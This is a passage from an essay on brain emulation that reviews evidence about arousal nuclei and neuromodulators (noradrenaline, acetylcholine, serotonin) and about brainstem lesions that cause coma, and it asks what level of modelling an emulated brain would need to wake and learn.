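| Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues | Two acetylcholine gains and one noradrenaline slope | 1 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Levels of three chemicals, changed at each sleep stage | 2 |
| Coronel | Coupling and slope, weighted by a regional map | 3 |
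| Kringelbach and colleagues | One neurotransmitter system coupled both ways to the cortex | 4, without a body |

The models match these levels only approximately. The Krishnan model sets parameters separately for the thalamus and cortex, which is a first step towards level 3. The sleep model at level 3 is fitted separately to each sleep stage, whereas a full timetable would run continuously. None of the six models simulates the arousal nuclei cell by cell.

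### What a match to brain recordings shows

Modellers call a network "awake" when its activity resembles a recording from an awake brain in some chosen respect. For the Krishnan model, the comparison used power in two frequency bands and a measure of synchrony. The group ran the network at many combinations of the three chemicals and sorted the results by these measures into ten clusters. Waking and REM sleep did not get separate clusters. Two of the clusters resembled either state, because both states have little power in either band. These measures therefore do not distinguish being awake from dreaming, although the experiences are very different.

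A good match is also weak evidence that the model has the right mechanism. Krishnan and colleagues got broadly the same sequence of stages when GABA release followed the measured levels, when it did not change at all, and when only the background level of inhibition changed. Dehaene and Changeux got their threshold both with cells that oscillate and with cells that fire at random. When Fink and colleagues rebuilt the Krishnan network with slightly more realistic cells, they had to cut some of the conductances by a quarter to get similar-looking results. This is normal practice in modelling, but it means that the parameters are partly chosen to make the output look right and cannot be taken as the brain's own settings.

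Still, the models show that a few parameters can be enough for waking-like activity, at least in networks of this size and for the crude features of the EEG. This bears on the first of the three questions about an emulation, whether it would be awake. If no setting of a few parameters could make a simulated cortex produce waking activity, levels 1 and 2 would be hopeless, and there would be little point in asking whether such an emulation is conscious.

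They are not evidence on the second question, whether it would be conscious. Researchers connect a pattern of brain activity with experience because people who show the pattern can report what they saw or dreamt, and the model supplies only the pattern. Dehaene and Changeux propose that a stimulus becomes conscious through ignition, and they derive predictions that can be tested in people, for example that a flash should have to last longer for a sleep-deprived person to see it. Confirming this prediction would support their account of human perception, but it wouldn't show that their 960 simulated cells see anything, and they do not claim that it would. They describe the network as "artificial and formal" and do not expect it to reproduce real thalamocortical networks exactly.

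The models are even less useful for understanding affect, because nothing in them is good or bad for the network. The histamine level in the Krishnan model changes spindles, and the gain in the Shine model changes synchrony. Dehaene and Changeux mention that reward-based evaluation systems help real organisms pick out relevant stimuli, but their model omits those systems.

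## Are the brain's own neuromodulatory signals simple enough for a few numbers?

A model that gives the cortex a single noradrenaline value can be faithful only if the real locus coeruleus sends a signal about that simple. For decades this was a reasonable assumption, because neuromodulatory nuclei are tiny, their axons branch across the whole forebrain, and they release their chemicals into fluid that many neurons share. One of the strongest recent results, from mice, also supports it. But since about 2018, recordings from the nuclei and from the cortex they supply have shown a good deal of structure that a few global numbers would leave out.

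### Predicting the cortex from the pupil

The pupil widens when an animal becomes more alert, even in steady light. The pupils of the mice in *Local and global contributions to hemodynamic activity in mouse cortex* widened by more than 20 per cent about 1.4 times a minute, for just under two seconds each time. The part of the blood signal common to the whole imaged cortex closely followed these changes.

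*Arousal as a universal embedding for spatiotemporal brain dynamics* (2025) predicts from this link that the pupil alone should be enough to reconstruct the slow activity of the entire cortex. A team led by Ryan Raut at Washington University in St. Louis tracked the pupils of awake mice while imaging neuronal calcium (which rises when neurons fire), metabolism and blood oxygen across the cortex.

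Their method, time-delay embedding, uses the pupil's recent sizes as well as its present one. Two photographs of a pendulum taken a moment apart show which way it is swinging, which a single photograph can't. Similarly, a series of pupil sizes can determine a hidden state with several dimensions, as long as those dimensions influence one another and so affect the pupil. The team reconstructed such a state and fitted a map from it to activity across the cortex. They report that this reproduced all three signals accurately on a timescale of seconds. They also linked behavioural and electrical recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of mouse data, to the same hidden state.

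If this holds up, a builder could describe much of arousal with a few variables. But these variables change from second to second, which makes them very different from a few fixed settings. The same arousal state also corresponds to different activity in different parts of the brain, so the builder would need that mapping too. Raut's team treats arousal as a process of the whole organism, including the cortex. An emulation would have to generate this process, which the pupil only tracks from outside.

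The measured strength of the link between pupil size and brain activity also depends heavily on how researchers average the data. In human brain scans, *Cortical synchrony is reduced in Alzheimer's disease and relates to arousal state* reports correlations between pupil size and cortical synchrony of 0.87 in healthy people and 0.91 in patients. The researchers sorted the scans into ten groups by pupil size and averaged within each group, which removes most of the moment-to-moment scatter. In healthy people, pupil size therefore explains 76 per cent of the variance among the ten averages (0.87 squared), but it could explain far less of the activity at any given moment. In anaesthetised rats, *Decoding the brain state-dependent relationship between pupil dynamics and resting state fMRI* found that the map of correlations between pupil and brain differed widely across 74 trials of 15 minutes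 each.

The pupil is not a good measure of noradrenaline. *Pupil diameter is not an accurate real-time readout of locus coeruleus activity* reports that identical pulses of light drove steady responses from locus coeruleus cells in mice, but the pupil's response varied a great deal between sessions. *Arousal elicits a brain-wide hemodynamic wave independent of locus coeruleus noradrenergic tone* reports that raising or lowering locus coeruleus activity in mice changed the size of the brain's blood signals but left the wave of activity that accompanies arousal largely intact. So even if a single arousal process organises the cortex, a builder can't treat it as noradrenaline and expect it to reproduce noradrenaline's other effects.

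### How far a released chemical spreads

Neuromodulator axons release their chemicals from varicosities, small swellings along their length. Some varicosities form synapses and pass the chemical to one neighbouring cell, while others release it to diffuse through the surrounding tissue, which is called volume transmission. The balance between the two is uncertain even for acetylcholine, the best-studied case. *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* (Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 14 and 66 per cent of acetylcholine varicosities in rodent cortex form synapses. Receptors outside synapses are evidence that acetylcholine spreads, but an enzyme in the tissue destroys it quickly, which limits how far it can go.

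Whether volume transmission justifies a single number depends on how far the transmitter acts from its release sites. Colangelo and colleagues counted varicosities in the part of the cortex that receives touch from the hindlimb, in two-week-old rats. For dopamine, the average over the six layers is about 0.27 per 1,000 cubic micrometres, though their stain may also have picked up some noradrenaline fibres. If dopamine acts up to 2 micrometres from its release site, as they assume, it reaches less than 1 per cent of the tissue. If it acts up to 20 micrometres away, the distance at which the simulations cited by Sandberg and Bostrom could still detect it, each point in the cortex is within reach of about nine sites on average. The first case would give small, separate pockets of dopamine, and the second a nearly uniform concentration. The effective distance probably lies somewhere between the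 two, because a detectable concentration may be too weak to matter.

Colangelo and colleagues then added the fibres to a detailed model of 163,528 cortical cells. They started it in a sleep-like state, with slow waves about twice a second, then drove the fibres at 20 pulses a second and measured how much the slow waves weakened. They ran each case once with all release at synapses and once with all release by spread.

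| | Acetylcholine | Dopamine | Serotonin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varicosities per 1,000 cubic micrometres (average of layers) | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Neurons reached by one fibre through synapses | 301 | 521 | 366 |
| Neurons reached by one fibre through spread | 7,105 | 4,378 | 3,463 |
| Assumed radius of spread (micrometres) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fall in slow-wave power, synapses only | 68% | 49% | 87% |
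| Fall with spread, 10% of fibres active | 78% | 50% | 99% |
| Fall with spread, 90% of fibres active | 99% | 68% | 97% |

(For dopamine released at synapses, their results give 49 per cent and their discussion gives 30.)

These findings partly support simple models, because sparse fibres have large effects and all three chemicals push the cortex away from its sleep-like rhythm. But their effects differ. Of the three, only serotonin brought in a faster rhythm of 5 to 8 cycles a second. Each chemical also excites some cells and inhibits others. In the model, for example, acetylcholine makes the deep pyramidal cells more likely to fire and those in the upper and middle layers less likely. One global number could still drive such a pattern if the builder supplies the right sign and strength for each cell type.

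In Colangelo and colleagues' model, strong volume release of acetylcholine stopped the slow waves completely and for a long time, which does not match recordings from animals. Synaptic release or weak spread matched them better. Newcastle University's press release, *How the brain's chemical messengers control consciousness and sleep* (2026), claims that this settles a long-standing debate, but Colangelo and colleagues say that both modes may operate and that a firm answer needs large three-dimensional electron-microscope reconstructions. Their model also has no noradrenaline, takes most of its dopamine effects from a different part of the cortex, and represents each chemical as an added current without changing the cell's own channels. The results are moderate evidence against a uniform bath of acetylcholine, and weaker evidence about the other two.

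### Groups of cells within the locus coeruleus

In rats under anaesthesia, most pairs of locus coeruleus cells do not fire together, which makes it harder to describe them all with one number. Totah, Neves and colleagues (2018) compared 3,164 pairs in *The Locus Coeruleus Is a Complex and Differentiated Neuromodulatory System*. Only 15 per cent fired in synchrony spontaneously, and 16 per cent in response to a stimulus. The correlations between the cells' spike counts were close to zero.

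Totah and colleagues followed this up in *Distinct ensembles in the noradrenergic locus coeruleus* (Noei, Zouridis et al., 2022). They recorded an average of 19 cells at a time in 15 anaesthetised rats, out of the roughly 1,600 in a rat's locus coeruleus. They then split the recorded firing into recurring patterns, each with a strength that varies over time. Multiplying each pattern by its strength and adding up the results approximately reproduces the original recording. The cells that are strongly active in one pattern form an ensemble.

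They found 146 ensembles, about ten per rat. A typical ensemble was active for about 114 milliseconds and then quiet for about 611. Some 47 per cent of the possible pairs of ensembles never became active at the same moment. The cells of an ensemble were mostly scattered through the nucleus, so an emulation could not capture the ensembles by dividing the nucleus into blocks.

In nine of the rats, Noei and colleagues also recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Only 28 per cent of the ensembles coincided with the textbook arousal response, in which fast activity in the cortex rises and slow activity falls. Another 23 per cent coincided with a rise at all frequencies, and about half with a fall at nearly all of them. The textbook response came from experiments that used electrodes or light to make the whole locus coeruleus fire at once. When two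 ensembles happened to fire together, 101 of 199 pairs coincided with the textbook response. The locus coeruleus may therefore seem simple partly because researchers stimulated all of it at once.

As a rough estimate, an ensemble that is active about 16 per cent of the time, and is described only as on or off in each tenth of a second, can carry at most about 6 bits a second. Ten independent ensembles could carry about 60, but the real figure is lower because the ensembles are not fully independent. By comparison, a timetable carries no information, since its values are known in advance.

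This evidence doesn't settle the question. Urethane is an anaesthetic that puts the cortex into a state much like deep sleep, and nobody knows whether the ensembles look the same in an alert animal. The cortex also sends signals to the locus coeruleus, so a cortical state could as easily cause an ensemble to fire as result from it. And the cortex may not be able to use all the detail. In the Colangelo model, the effect of acetylcholine decays over about 240 milliseconds when it is released at a synapse and about 610 milliseconds when it spreads through the tissue. If noradrenaline is similarly slow, the cortex would blur together events that last only 114 milliseconds, at least in cells that receive fibres from several ensembles.

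The imaging study *Cholinergic and noradrenergic axonal activity contains a behavioral-state signal* found that, in awake mice, activity in noradrenaline and acetylcholine fibres up to 4 millimetres apart rises and falls together as the animal becomes more alert or starts to move. But more local signals probably exist on top of this shared one, according to the paper's discussion, which describes the evidence for separate modules in the locus coeruleus as growing but still under debate.

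### Separate channels for acetylcholine and serotonin

The evidence for local signals is stronger for acetylcholine. The basal forebrain cells that release it have an orderly layout, and activating one part of the basal forebrain wakes only a limited part of the cortex, according to the same imaging study. Studies of receptor activation in mice also find that acetylcholine acts unevenly across the cortex, particularly while the animal runs. Its signals vary over much smaller distances too. *Theta-gamma coupling emerges from spatially heterogeneous cholinergic neuromodulation* shows that neighbouring recording sites, among four on a single electrode in the prelimbic cortex, a frontal area, picked up acetylcholine signals at different times.

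In the animal, one region can receive more acetylcholine while another receives less. A receptor map of the kind used at level 3 would not capture this, because receptor density in a region barely changes from one minute to the next, so under a single global signal the ratio between two regions stays the same. *Acetylcholine enhances deviance detection in Hodgkin-Huxley neuronal networks* describes a recent model that gives every neuron the same acetylcholine value, and lists this as a limitation.

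The brain also releases serotonin through separate groups of cells. In 2018 Ren and colleagues compared serotonin cells of the dorsal raphe that project to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, with cells that project to the central amygdala. The same group's later paper, *Single-cell transcriptomes and whole-brain projections of serotonin neurons*, reports that the two sets differ in their inputs, their targets, what makes them fire and their effects on behaviour. It adds that there must be more such sets, because neither of these reaches much of the thalamus or hypothalamus. A single serotonin value would make serotonin rise and fall together in the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, although the brain can adjust the two separately.

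Some cells also release more than one chemical. Most of the serotonin cells that reach the orbitofrontal cortex carry Vglut3, a protein that loads glutamate into the packets a neuron releases, so they probably deliver a fast excitatory signal along with the slow serotonin one. Locus coeruleus cells release peptides as well as noradrenaline. One number could represent the mixture if its proportions never changed. But neurons in general tend to need stronger or longer firing to release peptides than small molecules, so a burst probably delivers a different mixture from slow baseline firing.

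### Bursts and the control of learning

A single number has too few channels, and a fixed or timetabled one also leaves out responses to events as they happen. *Context-dependent relationships between locus coeruleus firing patterns and coordinated neural activity* (Joshi and Gold, 2022) reports recordings from the locus coeruleus and anterior cingulate cortex of awake monkeys. When baseline locus coeruleus activity rose, pairs of cingulate cells became less correlated. When an outside event triggered a brief locus coeruleus response, the pairs became more correlated. The firing rates of individual cingulate cells changed little in either case. A setting that only turned firing up or down would not reproduce these changes in correlation, and a single "more noradrenaline" number could not produce both the decrease and the increase.

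Harley and Yuan (2021), in *Locus Coeruleus Optogenetic Modulation*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments that stimulate the nucleus with light. Different patterns and rates of stimulation can have opposite effects on behaviour and can activate different neurons within the same target. Xiang, Harel and colleagues (2023), in *Locus coeruleus noradrenergic neurons phase-lock to prefrontal and hippocampal infra-slow rhythms*, found that locus coeruleus cells in rats performing a maze task fire in time with slow waves, which occur about once every two and a half seconds. These waves line up with events at crucial places in the maze.

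Timing matters most for learning. When two connected neurons are active together, the synapse between them becomes a candidate for change, and in many models a modulator decides whether the change goes through. Modellers often write this as:

Δw = η × e × M

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, η is a learning rate, e is a short-lived trace showing that the two neurons were recently active together, and M is the level of the modulator. Over N moments, the total change is η × N × (average e × average M + the covariance of e and M). The covariance is positive when the modulator tends to arrive just after this synapse has been active. If M is fixed, the covariance is zero.

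For example, suppose two synapses each have 100 candidate moments a day. M is normally 1 and jumps to 5 in a burst. Twenty of the first synapse's moments coincide with bursts, and none of the second's do. With η and e both set to 1, the first changes by 80 × 1 + 20 × 5 = 180 units and the second by 100. With M fixed at 1, both change by 100, so the emulation loses the information about which synapse's moments coincided with bursts. Some versions of the rule count only departures from the baseline, M − 1. The first synapse then changes by 80 and the second does not change, and with M fixed at 1 neither changes.

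Animal experiments support the general idea. According to Zhu (2022), in *A parallel channel of state-dependent sensory signaling by the cholinergic basal forebrain*, several studies have paired brief stimulation of the basal forebrain's acetylcholine cells with a sensory stimulus, which caused long-lasting changes in the sensory cortex. The experimenters triggered the bursts in those studies, but natural learning would need the cells to produce well-timed bursts by themselves. Zhu set out to test whether they do.

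### Minutes, days and months on a fixed setting

Nobody has run a large emulation under any of these schemes, so we can only infer how one would behave over time. An emulation with fixed settings might do rather well for a few minutes. It could probably see, speak and answer questions, because the cortex that does these things would be in a waking state. But at the rate found in mice, it would miss about fourteen surges of arousal in ten minutes, and its attention would not drift and recover in the usual way.

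A timetable would at least let the emulation sleep, but neither scheme solves the learning problem, because neither responds to events. Depending on the learning rule, the emulation would either remember a near miss with a car no better than the colour of the next car, or remember neither. A timetable could strengthen learning at a set hour, such as ten in the morning, but what the emulation did then would seldom be especially worth learning.

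Over months the errors would add up. If old changes don't fade, the gap of 80 units a day between the two synapses in the example grows to about 7,200 in three months. Across the cortex, habits, skills and dislikes would depend mostly on how often things happened, and little on whether they were surprising, rewarding or dangerous. The emulation might still seem normal in a short conversation while growing less and less like what the original person would have become. A builder could prevent the drift by freezing every synapse, but the emulation would then form no lasting memories.

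### Which level the evidence calls for

| Finding | What a replacement would need | Lowest adequate level | What its loss mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pupil's history predicts slow activity across the cortex | A few variables that change within seconds | 4 | Behaviour |
| Acetylcholine differs between regions at the same moment | A separate changing value for each region | 4 | Behaviour and learning |
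| Locus coeruleus cells fire in groups | Many noradrenaline signals | 4, possibly 5 | Behaviour, if the awake brain does the same |
| Serotonin cells form separate sets | Three or more serotonin signals, each with its own inputs | 4 | Behaviour, possibly feeling |
| One cell releases several transmitters | Several outputs, in a mixture that may change with firing | 4, possibly 5 | Unknown |
| Bursts and baseline have opposite effects | A response to single events within a fraction of a second | 4 | Behaviour and learning |
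| Modulators select which synapses change | Signals timed to what each synapse has just done | 4 | Learning |

Level 3 is not enough for any of these findings, because a receptor map shows where a signal will be strong but not when to send it. The simplest version of level 4, with one formula per chemical, would account for the first finding and most of what is known about bursts. The other findings need a version of level 4 with many more outputs.

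None of the evidence strictly requires level 5, since a formula with enough variables could imitate any nucleus. But the case for a formula weakens as it needs more variables. *Cellular composition and circuit organization of the locus coeruleus of adult mice* reports that there are at least two types of noradrenaline cell, and that close neighbours of the same type have direct electrical connections, forming small chain-like clusters. Writing hundreds of equations to imitate a nucleus of 1,600 cells would save almost nothing over simulating the cells. Both approaches also need data from awake brains that researchers mostly don't have.

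The implications for experience are much less certain than those for learning. None of the animal recordings measured experience, and the locus coeruleus ensembles come from anaesthetised animals. In people, most of the evidence comes from pupil measurements and is mixed. *Spectral signature and behavioral consequence of spontaneous shifts of pupil-linked arousal* links slow changes in pupil size to widespread changes in cortical rhythms, some of which affected how people judged what they saw. Quick constrictions and dilations had no detectable effect on those judgements. These results suggest that a slow arousal signal might be enough for ordinary visual perception. The experiment did not test fear, pleasure or pain, where a separate serotonin supply to the amygdala seems more likely to matter.

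## Which arousal nuclei can be lost without loss of consciousness?

If a brain stays awake after losing a nucleus, waking does not depend on that nucleus's signal, and an emulation could probably use a crude version of the signal even if the original is intricate. Since the 1930s, researchers have looked for such nuclei by cutting, poisoning or silencing parts of the arousal system. Animals stay awake after losing almost any single neuromodulator, but damage to a small part of the upper pons can cause coma, a state in which the patient is unaware and cannot be woken.

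### Cuts through the brainstem

In 1935 Frédéric Bremer cut through the brainstems of cats and recorded their EEG. After a cut through the midbrain, the EEG showed slow, synchronous waves like those of sleep, but after a cut between the brainstem and the spinal cord, the cats kept a normal cycle of sleep and waking. Most nerves of the head join the brainstem between these two cuts, so Bremer thought that the brain needs incoming sensation to stay awake. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022) describes how others followed up his results.

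In experiments published in 1949, Lindsley and colleagues used electric current to destroy parts of the midbrain in cats. Destroying the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem, left an EEG like that of coma, while destroying the sides and back of the midbrain did not. The same year, Moruzzi and Magoun reported that they could arouse cats by stimulating a zone running from the medulla to the thalamus. The stimulation stopped working after damage to the midbrain tegmentum but not after damage further out, so they concluded that arousal has its own route up the brainstem, separate from the main sensory pathways. *Coma and other disorders of consciousness* supports this, reporting that animals still responded correctly to signals they had learned after experimenters cut the sensory pathways at the sides of the brainstem and left the core intact.

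The stimulation results are weaker evidence than the lesion results. Moruzzi and Magoun used 50 to 300 pulses a second, far faster than most brainstem cells fire. Stimulating many other places, even nerves outside the brain, also wakes an animal. Grady and colleagues therefore give more weight to what happens when a group of cells is missing.

Later cuts narrowed the region needed for wakefulness to a few millimetres. Cats became comatose after a cut just in front of where the trigeminal nerve enters the pons, but not after a cut just behind it. This fitted Bremer's idea, because the trigeminal nerve carries sensation from the face, and the forward cut removed that sensation. In 1958 and 1959 Batini and colleagues tested the idea by tilting the cut, so that the forebrain lost the trigeminal nerve but kept more of the upper pons. The cats did not become comatose until a second cut, further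 forward, removed that piece of the pons. So something in the upper pons other than sensation from the face was keeping them awake.

### The forebrain can partly recover

Some animals came out of the coma that followed a midbrain cut, regaining fast, waking-like rhythms in the cortex and a daily cycle over the following month. Rats seem to recover faster than cats, and people who survive comas caused by brainstem strokes often follow a similar course.

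After a midbrain cut separates the forebrain from the brainstem, the forebrain can apparently regain the ability to wake. It still contains the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain, which have their own arousal cells. In 1977, experimenters activated the EEG of cats with midbrain cuts by stimulating the basal forebrain. Acetylcholine also activated the EEG after a midbrain cut, but it had no such effect when applied to a piece of cortex that had lost its inputs. Cortex isolated in this way produces slow, sleep-like waves if left alone. An emulation of only the cortex and thalamus would lack the hypothalamus and basal forebrain, which probably made recovery possible.

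A recovered EEG also doesn't prove experience, and a cat with a severed midbrain can't show much by its behaviour. Conversely, *Neurophysiology of the States of Sleep* points out that damage to the midbrain tegmentum breaks loops the animal needs to move, so an unresponsive animal might still have some "cerebral wakefulness".

### One chemical at a time

Since the 1990s researchers have been able to remove or silence one type of cell and leave its neighbours alone. They can breed mice that lack a chemical, or make chosen cells sensitive to light or to a designer drug and then switch them off. The experiments that Grady and colleagues review include these:

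| Group | What was missing | Effect on waking |
|---|---|---|
| Orexin | The chemical, in narcoleptic animals and people | Roughly normal amount, in fragments |
| Histamine | The enzyme that makes it, in mice | Slightly less |
| Noradrenaline | The enzyme that makes it, in mice | Normal in one laboratory, two hours less a day in another |
| Noradrenaline | Locus coeruleus activity, switched off with light | Slightly less, during the dark period |
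| Serotonin | Nearly all of it in the brain and spinal cord, in mice | More in a cool cage, normal at 33 °C |
| Dopamine | Activity of the ventral tegmental or the dorsal raphe group, in mice | About 30% less for either group |
| Acetylcholine (brainstem) | Cells of the pedunculopontine or laterodorsal nuclei, along with their neighbours | Unchanged or moderately less |
| GABA (basal forebrain) | Activity of these cells, in mice | 30% less |
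| Glutamate (parabrachial) | The protein that loads glutamate for release, in mice | Slightly less |

None of these animals fell into a coma. The largest drops in wakefulness involved dopamine and the GABA cells of the basal forebrain, but a mouse that is awake 30 per cent less is still awake for much of the day.

Experiments like these are easy to misread, as the serotonin results show. Cats with damage to the raphe stayed awake up to 90 per cent of the time, and researchers concluded that serotonin brings on sleep. Mice bred without serotonin also slept less, but they couldn't keep themselves warm, and in a warm cage they slept normally. An arousal nucleus may therefore affect waking through the body, so a simulated body with a fixed temperature would hide some of what serotonin does.

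Losing noradrenaline shortens the time an animal stays awake after an event more than it reduces waking in general. Mice without noradrenaline fall asleep sooner after mild stress. Rats with extensive damage to the locus coeruleus spent less time awake after experimenters put new objects in their cages, though their ordinary waking was normal. In an older experiment, a toxin removed noradrenaline from the cortex, and some rats then spent only 7 per cent of their time in active waking, but they still roused and behaved more or less normally when disturbed. Dopamine has a similar role. Mice with silenced ventral tegmental cells spent much less time awake after meeting good food, a female or the smell of a predator.

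Human evidence is more useful than any of this because people can report what they experience. The few people born with dopamine beta-hydroxylase deficiency lack the same enzyme as the noradrenaline-free mice, and they are awake and conscious. The drug atropine blocks one family of acetylcholine receptors throughout the brain. People given moderate doses had a slower EEG, lower mood and more difficulty with complex mental tasks, but they stayed awake and could hold a conversation. High doses cause drowsiness and coma. Because people can be awake with a slowed EEG, a builder who judged an emulation only by its computed EEG could wrongly conclude that it was asleep.

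Combined lesions are a better test than removing one chemical at a time, because the remaining chemicals may compensate for the missing one. If waking needed any two of six cell groups, for example, an animal would stay awake after losing any four and fall into a coma only after losing a fifth. According to *Neural Circuitry Underlying Waking Up to Hypercapnia*, cats and rats that lost both the acetylcholine and the monoamine cells of the upper brainstem still showed little change in waking. This is strong evidence that losing those cells doesn't explain the loss of waking in the transection experiments on cats. It doesn't show what happens when every chemical is lost at once, because the histamine, orexin and basal forebrain cells lie further forward.

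### The parabrachial nucleus

The parabrachial nucleus is the obvious remaining candidate for a nucleus that consciousness depends on. Zhou and colleagues count its glutamate cells among the main drivers of arousal. In 2011 Fuller and colleagues injected a toxin into this region in rats. The animals became unresponsive, and their EEG slowed to monotonous waves of less than one per second. Damage to the locus coeruleus, the dorsal raphe or the laterodorsal nucleus did not reduce waking.

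Grady and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this settles the matter. The toxin was meant to kill only cells with orexin receptors, but it killed other cells in the region too. Researchers who study taste and breathing have destroyed the parabrachial nucleus on both sides many times without reporting coma. When another group stopped the parabrachial cells of mice from releasing glutamate, ordinary waking changed only mildly. Nobody has reported a small lesion anywhere in the brain that puts a mouse into a coma.

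Breathing is another possible confound. In 1977 Jones and colleagues damaged the same part of the pons in cats, which became comatose for 12 to 48 hours. The cats' breathing also fell at first to two or three breaths a minute, which alone can make an animal unresponsive. So there is good evidence that parabrachial cells can wake an animal, but the evidence that waking requires them depends heavily on one experiment in rats.

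Fuller and colleagues also reported coma in rats about a week after large lesions of the basal forebrain. Grady and colleagues know of no other such report. Smaller lesions in the same region slow the EEG without ending wakefulness.

### Strokes in people

Strokes are imprecise lesions, but doctors can compare many patients. Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, studied 47 people with brainstem strokes, nine of whom were in a coma. In seven of the nine, the damage affected the tegmentum on both sides. The damage was confined to the pons in four patients and extended from the upper pons into the midbrain in the other five, so coma can occur with the midbrain intact. The coma patients' lesions overlapped most in an area containing the upper raphe nuclei, the locus coeruleus, the laterodorsal and parabrachial nuclei and part of the reticular formation,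 together with the fibres between them.

Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, compared 12 brainstem lesions that caused coma with 24 that did not. They tested the brainstem point by point and found one small site, in the upper pons towards the back and side, where damage was associated with coma. According to Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the ‘Seat of Human Consciousness’*, 10 of the 12 coma lesions included this site, compared with 1 of the 24 others. The site has a volume of 2 cubic millimetres and lies just in front of the locus coeruleus and beside the parabrachial nucleus (He and colleagues).

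This is the best human evidence that a particular site matters, but it doesn't show that 2 cubic millimetres of tissue keep a person awake. Two comatose patients had no damage at the site, and one patient with damage there was not comatose. The site is where the statistical link with coma was strongest, but strokes kill large areas at once, including fibres as well as cells.

Researchers have been misled before by lesions that destroy passing fibres as well as cells. In the epidemic of encephalitis lethargica that began during the First World War, some patients slept for weeks or months, and Constantin von Economo found damage at the back of the hypothalamus in those he examined. Large electrical lesions there made monkeys lethargic for a long time. But a toxin that kills cell bodies and spares passing fibres made cats sleepy only temporarily. Part of the lethargy probably came from damage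 to fibres from the brainstem.

A stroke at the front of the pons can cut the fibres that carry commands to the muscles but leave the tegmentum intact. This causes locked-in syndrome, in which the patient is awake, conscious and able to think, but cannot speak or move, except usually to blink or move the eyes. *Coma and other disorders of consciousness* describes a similar state in patients with advanced tetanus on artificial respiration, who can look comatose although they perceive normally. An emulation could likewise be mistaken for unconscious if its builder left out the brainstem's outgoing motor pathways along with the arousal nuclei.

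Damage to the cortex can also cause loss of consciousness. Snider, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, found that such damage tends to fall in places whose activity normally goes down when activity in the back of the brainstem goes up. Damage in these places may cause loss of consciousness partly through their connections to the brainstem site.

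### The routes from the brainstem to the cortex

A signal that replaces the arousal nuclei may not need to enter through the thalamus, although researchers long regarded it as the relay for arousal. Cats that had lost almost their entire thalamus were awake and moving within one to three days, though a normal waking EEG took ten days to return. Rats with very large thalamic lesions slept and woke for normal lengths of time, but their sleep lacked the usual spindles. In people, strokes confined to the thalamus did not end wakefulness. Strokes that seemed to be thalamic and caused coma or near-coma turned out to extend into the midbrain and pons.

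A substitute signal that reached the cortex only through the thalamus would therefore omit the lower route, through the hypothalamus and basal forebrain, which seems to be enough to keep a living animal awake. In *Neuroanatomic Connectivity of the Human Ascending Arousal System Critical to Consciousness*, Edlow, Takahashi and colleagues mapped the human pathways in three adult brains, two of them scanned after death, using a type of scan that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres. According to *Multimodal MRI reveals three-tiered pathological co-alterations in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, Edlow's group later mapped the pathways in more detail in post-mortem brains.

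In a second study led by Snider and described in the same paper, these scans showed that comatose patients had about 20 per cent fewer connections from the brainstem tegmentum to the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain. The drop was clear in the connections to the thalamus and hypothalamus but not in those to the basal forebrain. This is evidence against the idea that people wake mainly through the basal forebrain, but it is weak because the patients had severe head injuries with damage in many places, and the scans can't distinguish a dead connection from one that will recover.

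Like the wiring diagrams that emulation plans rely on, these maps show the routes of the fibres but not what the fibres release or how often they fire.

### One hidden group or many partners

Grady and colleagues give two main explanations for why cutting through the brainstem causes coma when losing any single known group of neurons does not. Either many groups keep the brain awake and can compensate for one another's loss, or one unidentified group is essential. They favour the second explanation because coma appears suddenly as the cut moves forward by a few millimetres, and because strokes that cause coma in people centre on one small area.

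Both facts fit an unidentified group, but they don't strongly favour it. Several nuclei lie within the same few millimetres of the pons, and their fibres run close together. If they back one another up, a cut that removes them all would cause a sudden coma even without an unidentified group, and so would a stroke where most of them overlap. The combined lesions are better evidence for such a group, since the known chemical cells of the upper brainstem could be lost together with little effect. That group would probably be glutamate cells in or near the parabrachial nucleus, although Grady and colleagues leave its identity open.

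If many arousal cell groups are interchangeable, almost any substitute that delivers enough total drive should work in an emulation. If one unidentified group is essential, an emulation could model every known neuromodulator perfectly and still never wake.

The evidence on the periaqueductal grey, a tube of cells around the fluid channel in the midbrain, is mixed. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, cite reports that large lesions on both sides of it abolish nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness in several mammals and in a few people. They also cite evidence that lesions confined to it abolish emotional expression but leave the animal awake and staring blankly. Both findings could be right if the large lesions also damaged neighbouring arousal pathways. An animal that shows no emotion may still feel some, so neither kind of lesion proves that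 feeling has gone.

### From a damaged brain to an emulation

A lesion removes a signal, whereas an emulation would replace the cells with a simplified signal. This makes the evidence on dispensable nuclei more reassuring. If mice stay awake with no noradrenaline at all, an emulation that holds noradrenaline at its usual waking level should stay awake too. But a bad substitute can do more harm than no signal. Devor and Zalkind put rats into a reversible coma by injecting tiny amounts of the anaesthetic pentobarbital into part of the midbrain tegmentum. When later experimenters silenced the same area with other drugs, or destroyed it, the animals stayed awake. The pentobarbital must have done something other than simply switch the area off, so a wrong signal could conceivably put an emulation to sleep even where a missing signal would not.

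The comas caused by damage to the upper pons show that a living cortex needs some input from there, at least at first. They do not show whether a constant current would be enough or whether the input must change with the brain's activity. In cats, stimulating the basal forebrain activated the cortex, which suggests that artificial stimulation can restore waking rhythms without the pons. This does not show that it can restore consciousness.

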